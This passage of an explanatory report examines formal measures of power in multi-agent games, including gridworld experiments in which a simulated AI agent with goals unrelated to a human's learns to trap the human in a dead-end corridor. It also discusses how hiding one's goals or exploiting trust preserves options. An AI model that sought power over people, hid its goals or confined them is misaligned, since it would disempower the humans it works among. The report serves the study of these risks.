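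When a commenter asked whether power-scarcity also holds outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos said that he and Turner thought so but had proved only limiting cases. He expected scarcity to depend on how similar the players' reward functions are. He argued that if POWER were scarce whenever players' goals were unrelated, that would be a direct reason to think an AI system with goals unrelated to human ones would compete with humanity for POWER.

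In June 2021, Stavrianos published a follow-up that tried to measure how well players' goals agree. He considered the covariance of the players' payoffs, which is negative in Matching Pennies when the players choose at random. But it is zero whenever nobody randomises, whatever the players want. He then turned to a pair of inequalities, which hold for every combination of actions a:

Σ_i u_i(a) ≤ max_a Σ_i u_i(a) ≤ Σ_i max_a u_i(a)

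The left-hand term is the total payoff the players get, the middle term is the highest total they could get together, and the right-hand term is the total they would get if each had their favourite outcome at once. The gap between the first two terms measures a failure to coordinate, and the gap between the last two measures a conflict of goals. Stavrianos's measure of alignment, α, is the middle term minus the right-hand term, so it is zero if one outcome is best for everyone and negative otherwise.

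| Game | Highest total payoff | Sum of individual best payoffs | α | Total POWER at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Driving | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 or 1 |
| Network | −2 | 0 | −2 | −6 |

Stavrianos did not claim that α was the right measure, and he ended by asking how it related to power-scarcity. When each player has a single goal, his inequalities give part of an answer. At equilibrium, total POWER equals the total expected payoff, so it cannot exceed the highest possible total. It therefore falls short of the sum of the individual best payoffs by at least the size of α. In Matching Pennies the shortfall is 2. In the network game it is 6, of which 2 comes from the conflict between the users' goals and 4 from their failure to coordinate on the correct software.

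This is only an upper limit on total POWER, and it holds only at equilibrium. When both players in Matching Pennies always choose heads, their total POWER is 2, above the limit of 0. No formula based on α alone could give the total, because the two equilibria of the driving game have the same α but different totals.

α also depends on the units used to measure payoffs. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number leaves that player's preferences unchanged, but halving player 1's payoffs in Matching Pennies changes α from −2 to −1. Adding up POWER across players has the same problem because it requires a common scale for their rewards. Stavrianos also noted that one very good but implausible outcome, such as winning the lottery, can change α drastically.

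More recent work on empowerment suggests that both the agents' relative strength and their objectives affect how scarce control is. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), two simulated pendulums are joined by a tendon, and each acts to maximise its influence over its own angle. When one is much stronger, it tends to hold itself upright and constrain the other through the tendon. When their strengths are similar, they can reach the upright position together, with high empowerment for both.

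In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that help one person in a gridworld while a bystander is present. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on its objective and abilities. It had no goal of harming the bystander, and the loss arose when it systematically chose actions that increased its user's empowerment at the bystander's expense.

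## Gridworld experiments with a human agent and an AI agent

The definition that Stavrianos developed with Turner covers only games played once, in which nobody can seek POWER. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) extended the measure to two agents that share a small world over many steps. Harris and Simon Suo, whose username is simonsdsuo, did this work at Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded. Agent H stands for a human, and agent A stands for a powerful AI system.

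The two agents occupy cells on a board called a gridworld. On each turn, each agent stays put or steps to a neighbouring cell, and both act at the same time. A state consists of both agents' positions.

Harris first calculated POWER for a single agent on the same boards. On a 3×3 board, the agent has the most POWER at the centre because every cell is within two steps. In a 7×7 maze, an agent with γ at 0.01 has the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends. As γ rises towards 0.99, the highest values concentrate in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris took this as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete for those cells, although results for one agent could not show it.

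### One agent learns before the other

A game can have several Nash equilibria with different values, as the driving game does, so equilibrium values may not define a unique POWER for each agent. The researchers avoid this problem by having the agents learn one after the other.

At first, A has no goal and picks at random among the available moves. For each reward function R_H, H learns the policy π_H that does best against this random A. Learning here means value iteration, which updates the estimated value of every state until the estimates settle. The researchers then freeze π_H, so H learns nothing more. For each combination of π_H and a reward function R_A, A learns the policy π_A that does best against the frozen policy. This setup represents an AI system that learns so much faster than a person that the person would seem not to learn at all.

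The agents' POWER is then what each can expect from state s when both follow these policies:

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V_H(s, γ | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V_A(s, γ | π_H, π_A) − R_A(s)]

V_H and V_A are the discounted rewards that H and A collect, and E is the average over pairs of reward functions drawn from a joint distribution D_HA.

A's POWER is still the value of its options, because A does as well as it can against π_H for each goal. This isn't true of H, because its policy was best only while A moved at random. For example, if A has a reason to stand in a doorway permanently, H can see A there but expects it to wander off, so H may keep waiting even though there is a longer way round. A player who could choose a best response, as in the one-shot definition, would take the detour. H's POWER can therefore be low because A has removed some of H's options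 or because H fails to use the options it still has.

What happens to H also depends on H's goal, because A learns its policy against π_H. If H's goal takes it into a narrow passage, A can plan for this. In the single-agent formula, by contrast, the set of possible futures is the same for every goal.

### Identical goals and independent goals

The researchers draw each agent's reward for each joint state uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of its rewards for other states. They use D_HA to set how closely the two agents' goals agree. The goals can be identical, so that both agents have the same reward in every state, or independent, so that one agent's rewards give no information about the other's. To get a correlation β between 0 and 1, they draw an identical pair of goals with probability β and an independent pair otherwise.

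The experiments compare β with the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all joint states. If the correlation is negative, states that improve one agent's prospects tend to worsen the other's.

The 3×3 board has 81 joint states. When the agents have identical goals, their POWER correlation is necessarily 1, because they always receive the same reward at the same time. H has more POWER when either agent is in a central position. H even has slightly more when A is in the centre and H is in a corner (0.921) than when they change places (0.914), presumably because A knows H's policy and can make better use of a good position.

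With independent goals, the POWER correlation falls to about −0.5. H still has more POWER when it is in the centre, but now has less when A is there. A's POWER depends on its own position and hardly at all on H's. The researchers call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", because the agents' prospects conflict even though their goals are unrelated.

The POWER correlation reaches zero when β is about 0.2. The researchers conclude that overcoming the conflict takes a real effort by the human to align the AI system's goals. But a β of 0.2 means that one AI system in five has exactly the human's goal and the other four have unrelated ones. The threshold could be quite different for a system that partly shares the human's goal, for instance by giving some weight to the human's rewards and some to its own. Each state's POWER at an intermediate β is a weighted average of its values for identical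 and independent goals, so the 0.2 threshold follows from those two cases and this way of mixing them.

### Forbidding the agents to share a cell

The larger experiment uses the 7×7 maze, which has 31 open cells and therefore 961 joint states. The agents' goals are independent throughout. In one version, the agents can pass through each other and stand in the same cell. In the other, Harris and simonsdsuo forbid this, which leaves 930 joint states and lets one agent block the other. The table shows the POWER correlations.

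| Discount rate | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule reduces the conflict between short-sighted agents and increases it between far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lose POWER when they are next to each other, because each is in the other's way. In one state with A in the corridor cell beside H, the rule lowers H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. When A is at a junction elsewhere, the rule barely changes H's POWER, from 0.653 to 0.651. The agents' shared interest in keeping apart makes the correlation less negative.

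When γ is 0.99, the rule lets A trap H in a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right corner by standing at the entrance. H's POWER is especially low in two cells of this corridor when A is two steps away from blocking the entrance. These are also the states in which A has the most POWER.

To trap H, A has to stay at the entrance and give up other places it could go. In reply to a comment, Harris noted that A has more POWER when it keeps its own options open than when it is confining H, but that being able to confine H is still valuable to A. The researchers also noticed that the advantage of a blocking position appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above 0.9, though they did not publish the data.

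These figures give little support to the idea that far-sighted agents compete because POWER is concentrated in fewer places. Conflict was weaker for the far-sighted pair when the agents could share cells, and the correlation was the same at both discount rates when they could not. The longer horizon mattered because it made blocking worthwhile, and blocking depends on the maze having a dead end. A alone could not seal H in on an open board or a ring of cells.

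### Why unrelated goals produce conflict

The agents' prospects conflict even though they can walk through each other, because the researchers attach rewards to joint states. For example, H might get a reward of 0.9 for being in the centre while A is in the top left corner, but only 0.1 if A is one cell further right. So whenever A moves, H faces a different set of rewards, as the researchers acknowledge.

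A simplified case shows how this lowers H's POWER. Suppose both agents care only about the next step, and H has two moves. H doesn't know where A will go, so it picks the move with the higher average reward over all of A's possible moves. A knows H's move and picks the move that gives A the most reward. Because the goals are independent, A's choice is no better or worse for H than a random one.

| Moves available to A | H's POWER | A's POWER |
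|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The more moves A has, the less H can control which joint state comes next. A's POWER would stay the same if H had more moves, because A knows H's choice in advance. This matches the experiments, where A's position affected both agents' POWER and H's position affected mainly its own. The values are also similar. If H has four moves, as it would at a junction with three exits, its POWER is about 0.67 when A has three moves and 0.65 when A has four. In the maze, H's POWER was 0.680 with A in a corridor and 0.653 with A at a junction.

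In this case, A makes the world less predictable for H just by moving where it chooses, without having to act against H.

If each agent cared only about its own position and the two could pass through each other, H's POWER would depend only on H's cell and A's only on A's cell. Since the 961 joint states include every pairing of cells, the correlation between the two agents' POWER would be exactly zero. The negative correlation in the version without blocking therefore comes from the reward distribution, which makes each agent care as much about the other's position as its own. The value A gets from trapping H probably depends on this too, because an agent that didn't care where H was would gain little from confining it except a clear path.

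People do care where others are and what they do, so goals of this kind are not absurd. But people usually care about only a few others, in a few respects, and are indifferent to where most strangers are standing. The researchers suggested trying other distributions, since real-world rewards are sparser than the ones they used and often follow power laws, with a few very large values.

### Correlation as a measure of conflict

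Unlike a sum of the players' POWER, the POWER correlation doesn't require a common scale for their rewards, because multiplying all of one agent's rewards by a positive number doesn't change the correlation. But for the same reason, the correlation doesn't show how much POWER the agents gain or lose. In the maze, moving A from a corridor to a junction reduced H's POWER by about 4%, and the correlation would be just as negative if every such loss were a hundred times smaller.

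The correlation also weights every joint state equally, including states that neither agent would choose to enter. It can also hide conflicts over particular things. The researchers give the example of two friends playing Minecraft, a game in which players mine materials and build with them. The friends might benefit from building together in most situations, which would make the correlation positive, but they still can't both mine the same block of gold.

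The correlation between rewards is even less reliable. Suppose A ranks a hundred outcomes from 1 to 100, and H ranks them in the same order except that A's favourite is H's worst. The correlation between their rankings is 0.94, yet if A can choose freely, it will choose H's worst outcome. The researchers recognise this problem and say a correlation coefficient would not be a useful measure of alignment in any real application.

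### A human who never learns about the AI system

The order in which the agents learn determines which one can exploit the other. A commenter accepted that AI systems would probably learn much faster than people in the long run, but doubted that they would in the short term. The researchers agreed and said their model was useful for the limiting case but not really for the transition. When another commenter asked about chess, the researchers answered that their definition is of little use for two roughly equal opponents and could represent only a human playing a superintelligent machine.

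H's ignorance is extreme even in the limiting case. A person who learned slowly would still eventually notice that the corridor was a trap. A's initial random policy also matters, because it determines what H prepares for. In early tests, H was more vulnerable to A after training against an agent that followed a fixed routine than after training against a random one.

Harris calls the results direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis, which seems too strong. The experiments calculate what optimal agents would do with goals drawn from a distribution the researchers chose, so they show that unrelated goals can lead to conflict under those conditions. They don't measure the goals of trained systems. Harris and simonsdsuo are more cautious in discussing limitations, describing their conclusions as based on anecdotal examples. They report only a handful of the hundreds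 of experiments they ran, and they say it would be good news if misalignment by default proved less robust than they think.

In October 2022, they released their code as POWERplay, an open-source Python toolchain, to make such checks easier. It can reproduce the figures from their experiments, and users can define their own worlds, policies and reward distributions. A good first test would use rewards that depend only on an agent's own position. No independent replication seems to have appeared. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* also includes a gridworld experiment, but it uses a different measure of human power and an AI system designed to increase that power, so it does not test the same claim.

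This kind of work is still hard to scale. A world with two agents and 31 cells has under a thousand joint states, but a third agent would raise that to almost 30,000. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) leaves it to a follow-up to develop algorithms for worlds too large for exact calculation. The stated hope is that these algorithms will eventually make it possible to study how such systems behave in large environments with real people.

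The experiments also leave out uncertainty about the other agent's intentions. One commenter imagined two agents who want the same house built but can't tell what the other is thinking. Each might protect itself and gather resources in case the other got the house wrong, and they could fight over those resources despite having the same goal. The researchers replied that their model offers little insight into this. A has complete information about H's policy, and H never considers that A exists, so neither has to work out what the other is thinking.

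## Options that depend on what other agents believe and how they react

Neither agent in the gridworld experiments had to guess what the other was thinking, but people usually do, and they act on their guesses. A landlord who suspects that an applicant plans to open a nightclub will refuse the lease, so the applicant's own goal leaves them with fewer options. The single-agent theorems exclude cases like this at one step of their proof.

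### The step that needs a fixed set of futures

Turner and colleagues compare two sets of futures, A and B, where B contains a copy of A under some relabelling φ of the states. Write φ·D for the distribution D with the rewards swapped in the same way. In its simplest form, their lemma E.21 states that

E_{R∼D}[max_{a∈A} a·R] ≤ E_{R∼φ·D}[max_{b∈B} b·R]

Lemma E.24 applies this inequality in both directions, which gives the familiar matching of swapped goals, with averages in place of single values.

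In this argument, A and B are the same sets before and after the swap. If other people react to the agent's goal R, the larger set depends on that goal and becomes B(R). The futures an agent would want under the swapped goal may then disappear as soon as it has that goal.

The same thing can happen even if nobody can observe the agent's goal. Suppose other people know only D, which gives the probability of each goal. Replacing D with φ·D changes what they expect and therefore what they do. This is clearest when D puts all its weight on one goal, which Turner and colleagues explicitly allow, because anyone who knows D then knows the agent's goal.

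### A guard and a porter

An example invented for this report shows how large the effect can be. One room has exits to two places, X and Y, and another has a single exit to Z. The agent chooses a room, leaves through an exit and stays in the place it reaches. The rewards of the three places are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the first room is worth 2/3 on average and the second 1/2. Ignoring ties, the three places can be ranked in six ways, and the two-exit room is better in four of them.

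Now suppose a guard in the two-exit room can tell which exit the agent prefers and always locks it. The agent then gets the lower of the two rewards, which averages 1/3, and the two-exit room is better under only two of the six rankings.

The matching of goals fails when the guard is present. A goal that assigns 1 to Z, ½ to X and 0 to Y favours the one-exit room. If we swap the rewards of X and Z, the new goal favours the two-exit room when there is no guard. But the guard now locks the exit to X, so the agent would get 0 from Y in the two-exit room and ½ from Z in the one-exit room. The new goal therefore favours the one-exit room too.

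If the guard locks the preferred exit with probability p and the other exit otherwise, the room is worth 2/3 − p/3. The two rooms are worth the same when p is one half, which is how often a guard who knows nothing about the agent would lock the preferred exit. If the guard knows enough about the agent's goal to do better than chance, the room with more exits is worth less.

A guard who can lock only one exit matters less as the number of exits grows. With n exits, the agent gets its second choice, which is worth (n−1)/(n+1) on average. That is 1/2 with three exits, the same as in the unguarded room, and 3/5 with four.

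The result also depends on the guard watching only one of the rooms. If the guard did the same in both, an agent in the one-exit room would be shut in and get nothing, so the two-exit room would again be better. More generally, the second-best member of a set is at least as good as the second-best member of any copy inside it, so the original matching still works when a guard removes the agent's first choice from both sets. To reverse the theorem's conclusion, others have to react more strongly against the agent with more options. This is plausible, since banks check large transfers more carefully than small ones, and countries watch strong neighbours more closely than weak ones.

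Someone who wants to help has the opposite effect. Suppose there is no guard, and a porter in the one-exit room has keys to two more places, V and W, and will open whichever one the agent prefers. The agent can then reach the best of three places, which is worth 3/4 on average. The other room is worth only 2/3, even though each room has two open doors once the porter has acted. The agent should tell the porter its goal so that the porter opens the right door, whereas it should hide its goal from the guard.

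### Giving up an option in Chicken

So far the agent's options have changed because others learned about its goal. Its options can also change because others learn that it has fewer of them. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. The agent's payoff is listed first.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
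|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, each driver swerves with probability one half and expects a payoff of 2.

Suppose the agent tears off its steering wheel and can no longer swerve. The effect on its best attainable payoff depends on which of the three assumptions we make about other players.

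| Assumption about the other driver | Agent can swerve | Agent cannot swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Does their worst | 1 | 0 |
| Swerves half the time, whatever happens | 2 | 2 |
| Sees what the agent has done and responds | 2 | 4 |

In the first two rows, losing an action cannot help, just as in an MDP. In the third row, the drivers start from the mixed equilibrium. Once the other driver sees that the agent must go straight, they can either swerve for a payoff of 1 or crash for a payoff of 0, so they swerve.

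In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls hitting on this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He called it commitment, and argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He added that freedom "may be freedom to capitulate". In Chicken, a working steering wheel gives a driver this kind of freedom, because the driver can still swerve.

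Commitment works only through the other driver's beliefs. If the other driver thinks the agent will go straight with probability q, swerving gives them 3 − 2q and going straight gives them 4 − 4q, so they swerve when q is above one half. An agent without a steering wheel therefore gets 4 if q is slightly above one half and 0 if it is slightly below. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that in deterrence it does not always help to be, or to seem, fully rational, cool-headed and in control. A reputation for recklessness might push q above one half even if the driver keeps the steering wheel.

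In Chicken, two drivers who both tear off their steering wheels will crash. Commitment also gains nothing in a two-player constant-sum game, because an opponent who sees the restriction can only use it against the player who made it. If player 1 in Matching Pennies glues their coin to the table with heads showing, player 2 shows tails, and player 1's payoff falls from 0 to −1. A committed driver in Chicken exploits the fact that both drivers want to avoid a crash. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, the committed driver gains 2 and the other loses only 1, because they avoid the crashes that would otherwise happen a quarter of the time.

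### Averaging over goals in Chicken

POWER averages over goals that the agent may not have, so we should also ask what commitment is worth to a driver with random goals. Suppose the driver's rewards for the four outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, while the other driver keeps the payoffs in the table. If the driver can still swerve and the other driver swerves half the time, each of the driver's two actions is worth the average of two random rewards. The better action has an expected value of 37/60, or about 0.62. A driver whose commitment makes the other swerve gets the reward of a single outcome, which averages 1/2.

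So commitment lowers POWER, although it doubles the payoff of a driver who wants to win at Chicken. A driver who tears off the wheel without anyone noticing also gets 1/2 on average, since the other driver is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so the expected payoff is the average of two random rewards. The average is the same whether the commitment works or fails, because a driver with random goals is as likely to prefer a crash as to prefer the other driver giving way.

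The definition does give some value to being able to commit. Suppose the driver learns their goal first and can then visibly lock the wheel in either position. If they lock it straight ahead, the other driver swerves, and if they lock it into a swerve, the other driver goes straight. The driver can therefore choose the better of two outcomes, which is worth 2/3 on average, compared with 37/60 for a driver who cannot commit. Under random goals, a driver is best off when they can commit but have not yet done so.

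One response is to define power over more realistic goals, since people seldom want to crash. A successful commitment would then count toward a driver's power again, but only if the calculation also included the other driver's response. Stavrianos and Turner's definition for several players leaves that response out because it holds everyone else's strategy fixed. In at least one later measure, commitments do count toward power.

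Turner was aware of the gap and, in the discussion under the post, described the "logical time" aspects of power in games. One decision comes before another in logical time if the second agent treats the first agent's decision as settled when making its own, whichever acts first by the clock. His example is also Chicken. If you are convinced that I will tear off my steering wheel, my decision precedes yours, and I can bully you into swerving. Some ways of making decisions might be very good at getting an agent into this position. Turner called the problem intriguing but put it outside the scope of the definition, because he and Stavrianos wanted to understand competition over resources.

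Leaving other agents' expectations out of a first definition was reasonable, but they are hard to separate from resources. A line of credit, for example, is a resource just as money in a safe is, but it consists largely of the lender's expectations about what the borrower will do.

### Extra information and extra options

A lone agent cannot expect to lose by learning something for free, since it can ignore what it learns. If r(a) is the reward for action a and y is the information, then

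E_y[max_a E(r(a) | y)] ≥ max_a E[r(a)]

The agent chooses after seeing y on the left side of the inequality, and without seeing it on the right. The inequality assumes that r(a) has the same distribution in both cases. In a game, this assumption is false if the other players know what the agent has access to.

Suppose two farmers know that exactly one of their fields will flood, and each thinks both fields are equally likely to be the one. The dry field will produce 100 sacks of grain and the flooded one none. A farmer with w sacks values them at √w, because each extra sack matters less than the one before. Without an agreement, each farmer's expected value is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. If they agree beforehand to split the harvest equally, each is sure of 50 sacks, worth about 7.1.

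Now one farmer gets a perfect forecast before signing, and the other doesn't know this. The informed farmer signs only when their own field is going to flood, and expects (10 + 7.1)/2, or about 8.5. But if the other farmer knows about the forecast, they will take the informed farmer's willingness to sign as evidence that their own field will stay dry. They will refuse, and both the informed farmer and the other will again expect 5.

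An extra option can also leave its owner worse off. Both users in the network game were worse off for having the defective software, and sometimes an option hurts its owner even when nobody else has it. Suppose a borrower needs 100 for a project that will bring in 150, and promises to repay 120. If the borrower has no way to avoid repaying, the lender makes the loan and the borrower keeps 30. If the borrower can disappear with all the money and cares only about money, a lender who knows this will not lend, and the borrower gets nothing.

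| The agent's advantage | Does not have it, and others know | Has it, but others think it does not | Has it, and others know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood forecast | 7.1 | 8.5 | 5 |
| The option of not repaying | 30 | 150 | 0 |
| The option of swerving in Chicken | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In every row, the agent does worst when others know about its advantage. Having the advantage secretly is never worse than lacking it, because the others behave as they would if the agent didn't have it.

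The multi-agent definition covers the comparison between the first two columns but not the change to the third. If the other farmer signs, the forecast raises the informed farmer's best expected payoff from 7.1 to 8.5. If the other farmer refuses, that payoff is 5 with or without the forecast. The loss from 7.1 to 5 comes entirely from the other farmer switching from signing to refusing, so no comparison that holds the other farmer's strategy fixed can show it.

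Someone who wants to keep an option may therefore have good reason to hide it, and someone who cannot hide it may prefer to give it up. For example, a borrower who puts up their house as security gives up the option of disappearing without losing the house.

### Trust, reputation and credit

The lender in the example loses 100 if the borrower disappears and gains 20 otherwise, so lending is worthwhile when the probability of repayment is at least 5/6. Suppose two applicants have the same skills, savings and plans, but the lender thinks one will repay with probability 0.85 and the other with probability 0.80. The first can carry out the project and the second can't. A false rumour could reverse their positions without either of them doing anything.

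Physical strength can matter in the same indirect way. Schelling mentions pedestrians who cross busy streets against the lights and deter trucks by walking in front of them. They can do this only because they expect the drivers to brake. He also argues that the West stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because the Soviet Union seemed strong enough, and likely enough to react militarily, to make intervening not worth the risk. The West did not have to believe the Soviet Union was stronger. If the West had expected no reaction, it would have had the same troops and aircraft, but the option of intervening would have been worth far more.

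Trust creates some options that last only while others expect the agent not to use them. A club's treasurer can sign cheques because the members think the treasurer won't empty the account. On the dispositional view, even an honest treasurer has the power to empty it. The members recognize this power too, so they choose treasurers carefully.

But to measure this power, we must decide what happens to the members' beliefs when we vary the treasurer's goal. If we hold their actual beliefs fixed, the treasurer could achieve many goals, including dishonest ones. If we assume instead that the members believe the treasurer's goal is drawn from the distribution we are averaging over, and half of the goals in it are dishonest, they would never hand over the cheque book. The treasurer would then have almost no power, even for honest purposes.

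Both calculations are useful. The first measures what someone the members already trust could do with that trust, so it is the one to use for judging how much damage a trusted person or AI system could do. The second measures what someone could do if others knew only how common each goal was. The Bayesian-game definition is better suited to the second calculation, although the first is closer to what we mean by "power" when we worry about treasurers.

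### Putting beliefs into the state

A natural repair is to treat beliefs as part of the environment by including the lender's opinion of the borrower in the state. Trust then becomes an asset the agent can build up or destroy. Suppose the lender thinks a new borrower is honest with probability 0.8. Honest borrowers always repay, and the lender assumes that dishonest ones repay each loan with probability one half. The lender therefore expects repayment with probability 0.9 and makes the loan. After one repayment, the lender's confidence that the borrower is honest rises to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. After one default, it falls to zero and the borrower gets no more loans. This fits in an MDP, where a borrower with a good record has more POWER than one with a bad record if most of the borrower's possible goals require money.

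However, the lender's rule relies on a guess about how dishonest borrowers behave, and that guess may be inconsistent with the model. A borrower who cares only about money, and whose discount rate is 0.7, gets 30/(1 − 0.7) = 100 by repaying forever and 150 by disappearing with the first loan, so he never repays. The true probability that a new borrower repays is then 0.8, and the lender loses 4 on an average loan. A lender who works this out will stop lending to newcomers, including the honest ones. The transition rule and the agents' policies therefore depend on each other, and the modeller has to solve a game to find a rule and policies that are consistent.

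It also matters whether the agent can observe what others think of it. Turner argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that modellers cannot choose the states freely, because the state is whatever the agent takes as input. The model is an MDP only if the agent's next observation depends solely on its present observation and latest action. This condition fails if a borrower never sees the lender's files, because two borrowers with identical observations can then get different answers to the same application. The borrower then has to form beliefs about the lender's beliefs, and a careful lender will try to guess the borrower's beliefs in turn.

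Turner wrote this in reply to a version of the action-log objection that replaces the log with a student's unread blog. He answers that whether the blog belongs in the state is a factual question about the agent's inputs. This addresses the charge that the modeller's choice is arbitrary, but not the case of agents whose inputs do contain such a record. For example, a trader on an auction site can see every review and message in their own history. If each possible history gets its own independent reward, a trader who is banned from selling but can still post messages has as many different futures as one with a thriving business. To avoid this result, the modeller must again make an assumption about which differences between states most goals ignore.

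### Several equilibria

A game may have more than one equilibrium even when the rules, the payoffs and everyone's beliefs about goals are settled. In Chicken, the agent's expected payoff is 4 in one equilibrium, 2 in another and 1 in the third. Suppose the agent can either enter this game or take an empty road worth 2.5 to it. Entering the game leads to higher POWER than taking the road if drivers there usually give way to newcomers, but to lower POWER in the other two equilibria. A definition that takes the strategy profile as an input gives the right number for each equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which one the agent should expect.

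Lending has the same problem. Suppose the borrower and the lender deal with each other indefinitely, the discount rate is 0.9, and the borrower again cares only about money. Repaying forever is worth 30/(1 − 0.9) = 300 to the borrower, twice as much as disappearing. If the lender lends as long as the borrower has always repaid, the borrower repays, and both gain. But in another equilibrium, the lender never lends because they expect the borrower to disappear, and the borrower would disappear with any loan because they expect never to get another. The borrower has the same money, skill, patience and goals in both equilibria.

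The gridworld researchers avoided choosing among equilibria by having the agents learn in a fixed order. Another option is to report the lowest and highest equilibrium values, which in Chicken are 1 and 4. This is more honest than picking one value without a reason, but it leaves most pairs of situations unranked when the ranges are wide. Averaging the equilibria requires estimating how likely each one is, and that depends on things like habit, precedent and who spoke first, which the description of the game doesn't include.

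Someone who can influence which equilibrium occurs has a kind of power that a list of their physical options would leave out. Suppose a police officer watching a game of Chicken signals one driver to go straight and the other to swerve. If each driver expects the other to obey, each does best by obeying, since the first gets 4 instead of 3 by going straight and the second gets 1 instead of 0 by swerving. The officer can decide which driver gets 4 without touching either car, but only while each driver expects the other to obey.

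## Power over other agents, and measures built for several agents

The police officer in the game of Chicken has power over two people, because each does what the officer signals. POWER counts this like any other ability to bring about outcomes, such as the ability to operate two machines. Political scientists have long studied the ability to get other people to do things as a distinct kind of power, and their definitions help show what POWER leaves out.

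### Kindness, threats and luck

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured this as the probability that B does the thing if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A doesn't. *Power and Luck* (2012) discusses a broader definition from Brian Barry, in which power is the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants, whether or not the outcome is somebody's behaviour.

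Unlike POWER, both definitions compare what happens with what would have happened anyway. Suppose a widow's neighbours always know what she needs and provide it before she asks. She has the highest possible POWER, although nothing she does makes a difference. On Barry's definition, she is lucky but has no power.

Now suppose the widow has to ask. She wants one of three jobs done, and her neighbour will do whichever one she names. A landlord's tenant will also do whichever of three jobs the landlord names, because the landlord evicts anyone who refuses. If the job each wants is worth 1 and anything else 0, the widow and the landlord both have a POWER of 1. Dahl's measure is also 1 for both, as long as neither the neighbour nor the tenant would have done the job unprompted.

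The sociologist Max Weber's definition of power, quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, does separate them. Weber defined power as the chance of carrying out one's will even when others resist. To apply this, we need to know why the helpers comply. Suppose each helper loses 1 through the effort of doing the job. The neighbour gains 2 from pleasing the widow, while the tenant gains nothing from pleasing the landlord but would lose 3 if evicted.

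| | Helper's payoff for doing the job | Helper's payoff for refusing | POWER of the person asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widow, neighbour likes her | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Widow, neighbour stops liking her | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Landlord, tenant dislikes him | −1 | −3 | 1 |

The widow and the landlord differ only when we change what the helpers want and let them respond, so a calculation with fixed strategies does not show the difference. The helpers' own POWER also differs. The neighbour's best payoff is 1 and the tenant's is −1, whereas each would get 0 if nobody asked. Measuring how one person's presence changes another's POWER would therefore capture much of what we mean by coercion.

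The calculation would miss some of this power. If the landlord persuades his tenant that serving him is an honour, the tenant's payoffs become the same as the neighbour's, and the arrangement counts as kindness. The sociologist Steven Lukes argues that power can work this way, by misleading people into supporting leaders and policies that harm their interests. Economists usually take preferences as given, and so do all the calculations above. *Power and Luck* argues that the limitations of the rational-choice approach are clearest in the way Barry and a later writer, Keith Dowding, try to separate power from luck.

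### IMPACT

*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* presents Dahl's definition alongside the idea that influence is the ability to narrow the range of outcomes. Stavrianos takes a similar approach in *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, which he describes as informal and unreviewed. IMPACT measures how much a player's choice changes the expected value of an outcome variable Y, which could be a player's reward or something nobody is trying to influence.

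Stavrianos represents a game as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The players' strategies, including any random choices, are fixed. In essence, the IMPACT of a variable X on Y is

IMPACT(X) = E[Y | X, parents of X] − E[Y | parents of X]

where the parents of X are the variables with arrows pointing to it. IMPACT is therefore how far the expected outcome moves when we learn X, if we already know what X directly depends on.

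Suppose three players each toss a coin. The expected number of heads is 1.5, but it is 2 if player 1's coin shows heads and 1 if it shows tails. The coin's IMPACT on the number of heads is therefore +½ or −½. Now suppose the players win if the number of heads is odd. Their chance of winning is one half whichever side player 1's coin shows, so the coin's IMPACT on winning is zero. The same is true of the other two coins, although any player who could see the others' coins and choose their own side could decide the result.

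The definition includes the parents because of a third game. A referee tosses a coin, everyone shouts the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. Players who shout "heads" always win, but shouting doesn't cause the win. The toss determines what they shout, so the shout has no IMPACT, while the toss has an IMPACT of +½ or −½.

Stavrianos proves that the variances of all the variables' IMPACTs add up to at most the variance of Y. If Y is the number of heads, each of the three coins contributes ¼, and the total of ¾ equals the variance of Y. If Y is whether the number of heads is odd, the total is zero, although the variance of Y is ¼. The proof limits total IMPACT in every game, whereas two players in Matching Pennies can both have the highest possible POWER.

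For the widow and the landlord, the IMPACT of asking depends on which outcome we choose as Y. If Y is whether the roof is mended, and each is equally likely to want any of the three jobs, asking for that job raises the probability that it is done from 1/3 to 1, an IMPACT of 2/3 in both cases. But if Y is the helper's payoff, and each asks for a job on half of all days, asking has an IMPACT of +½ on the neighbour and −½ on the tenant.

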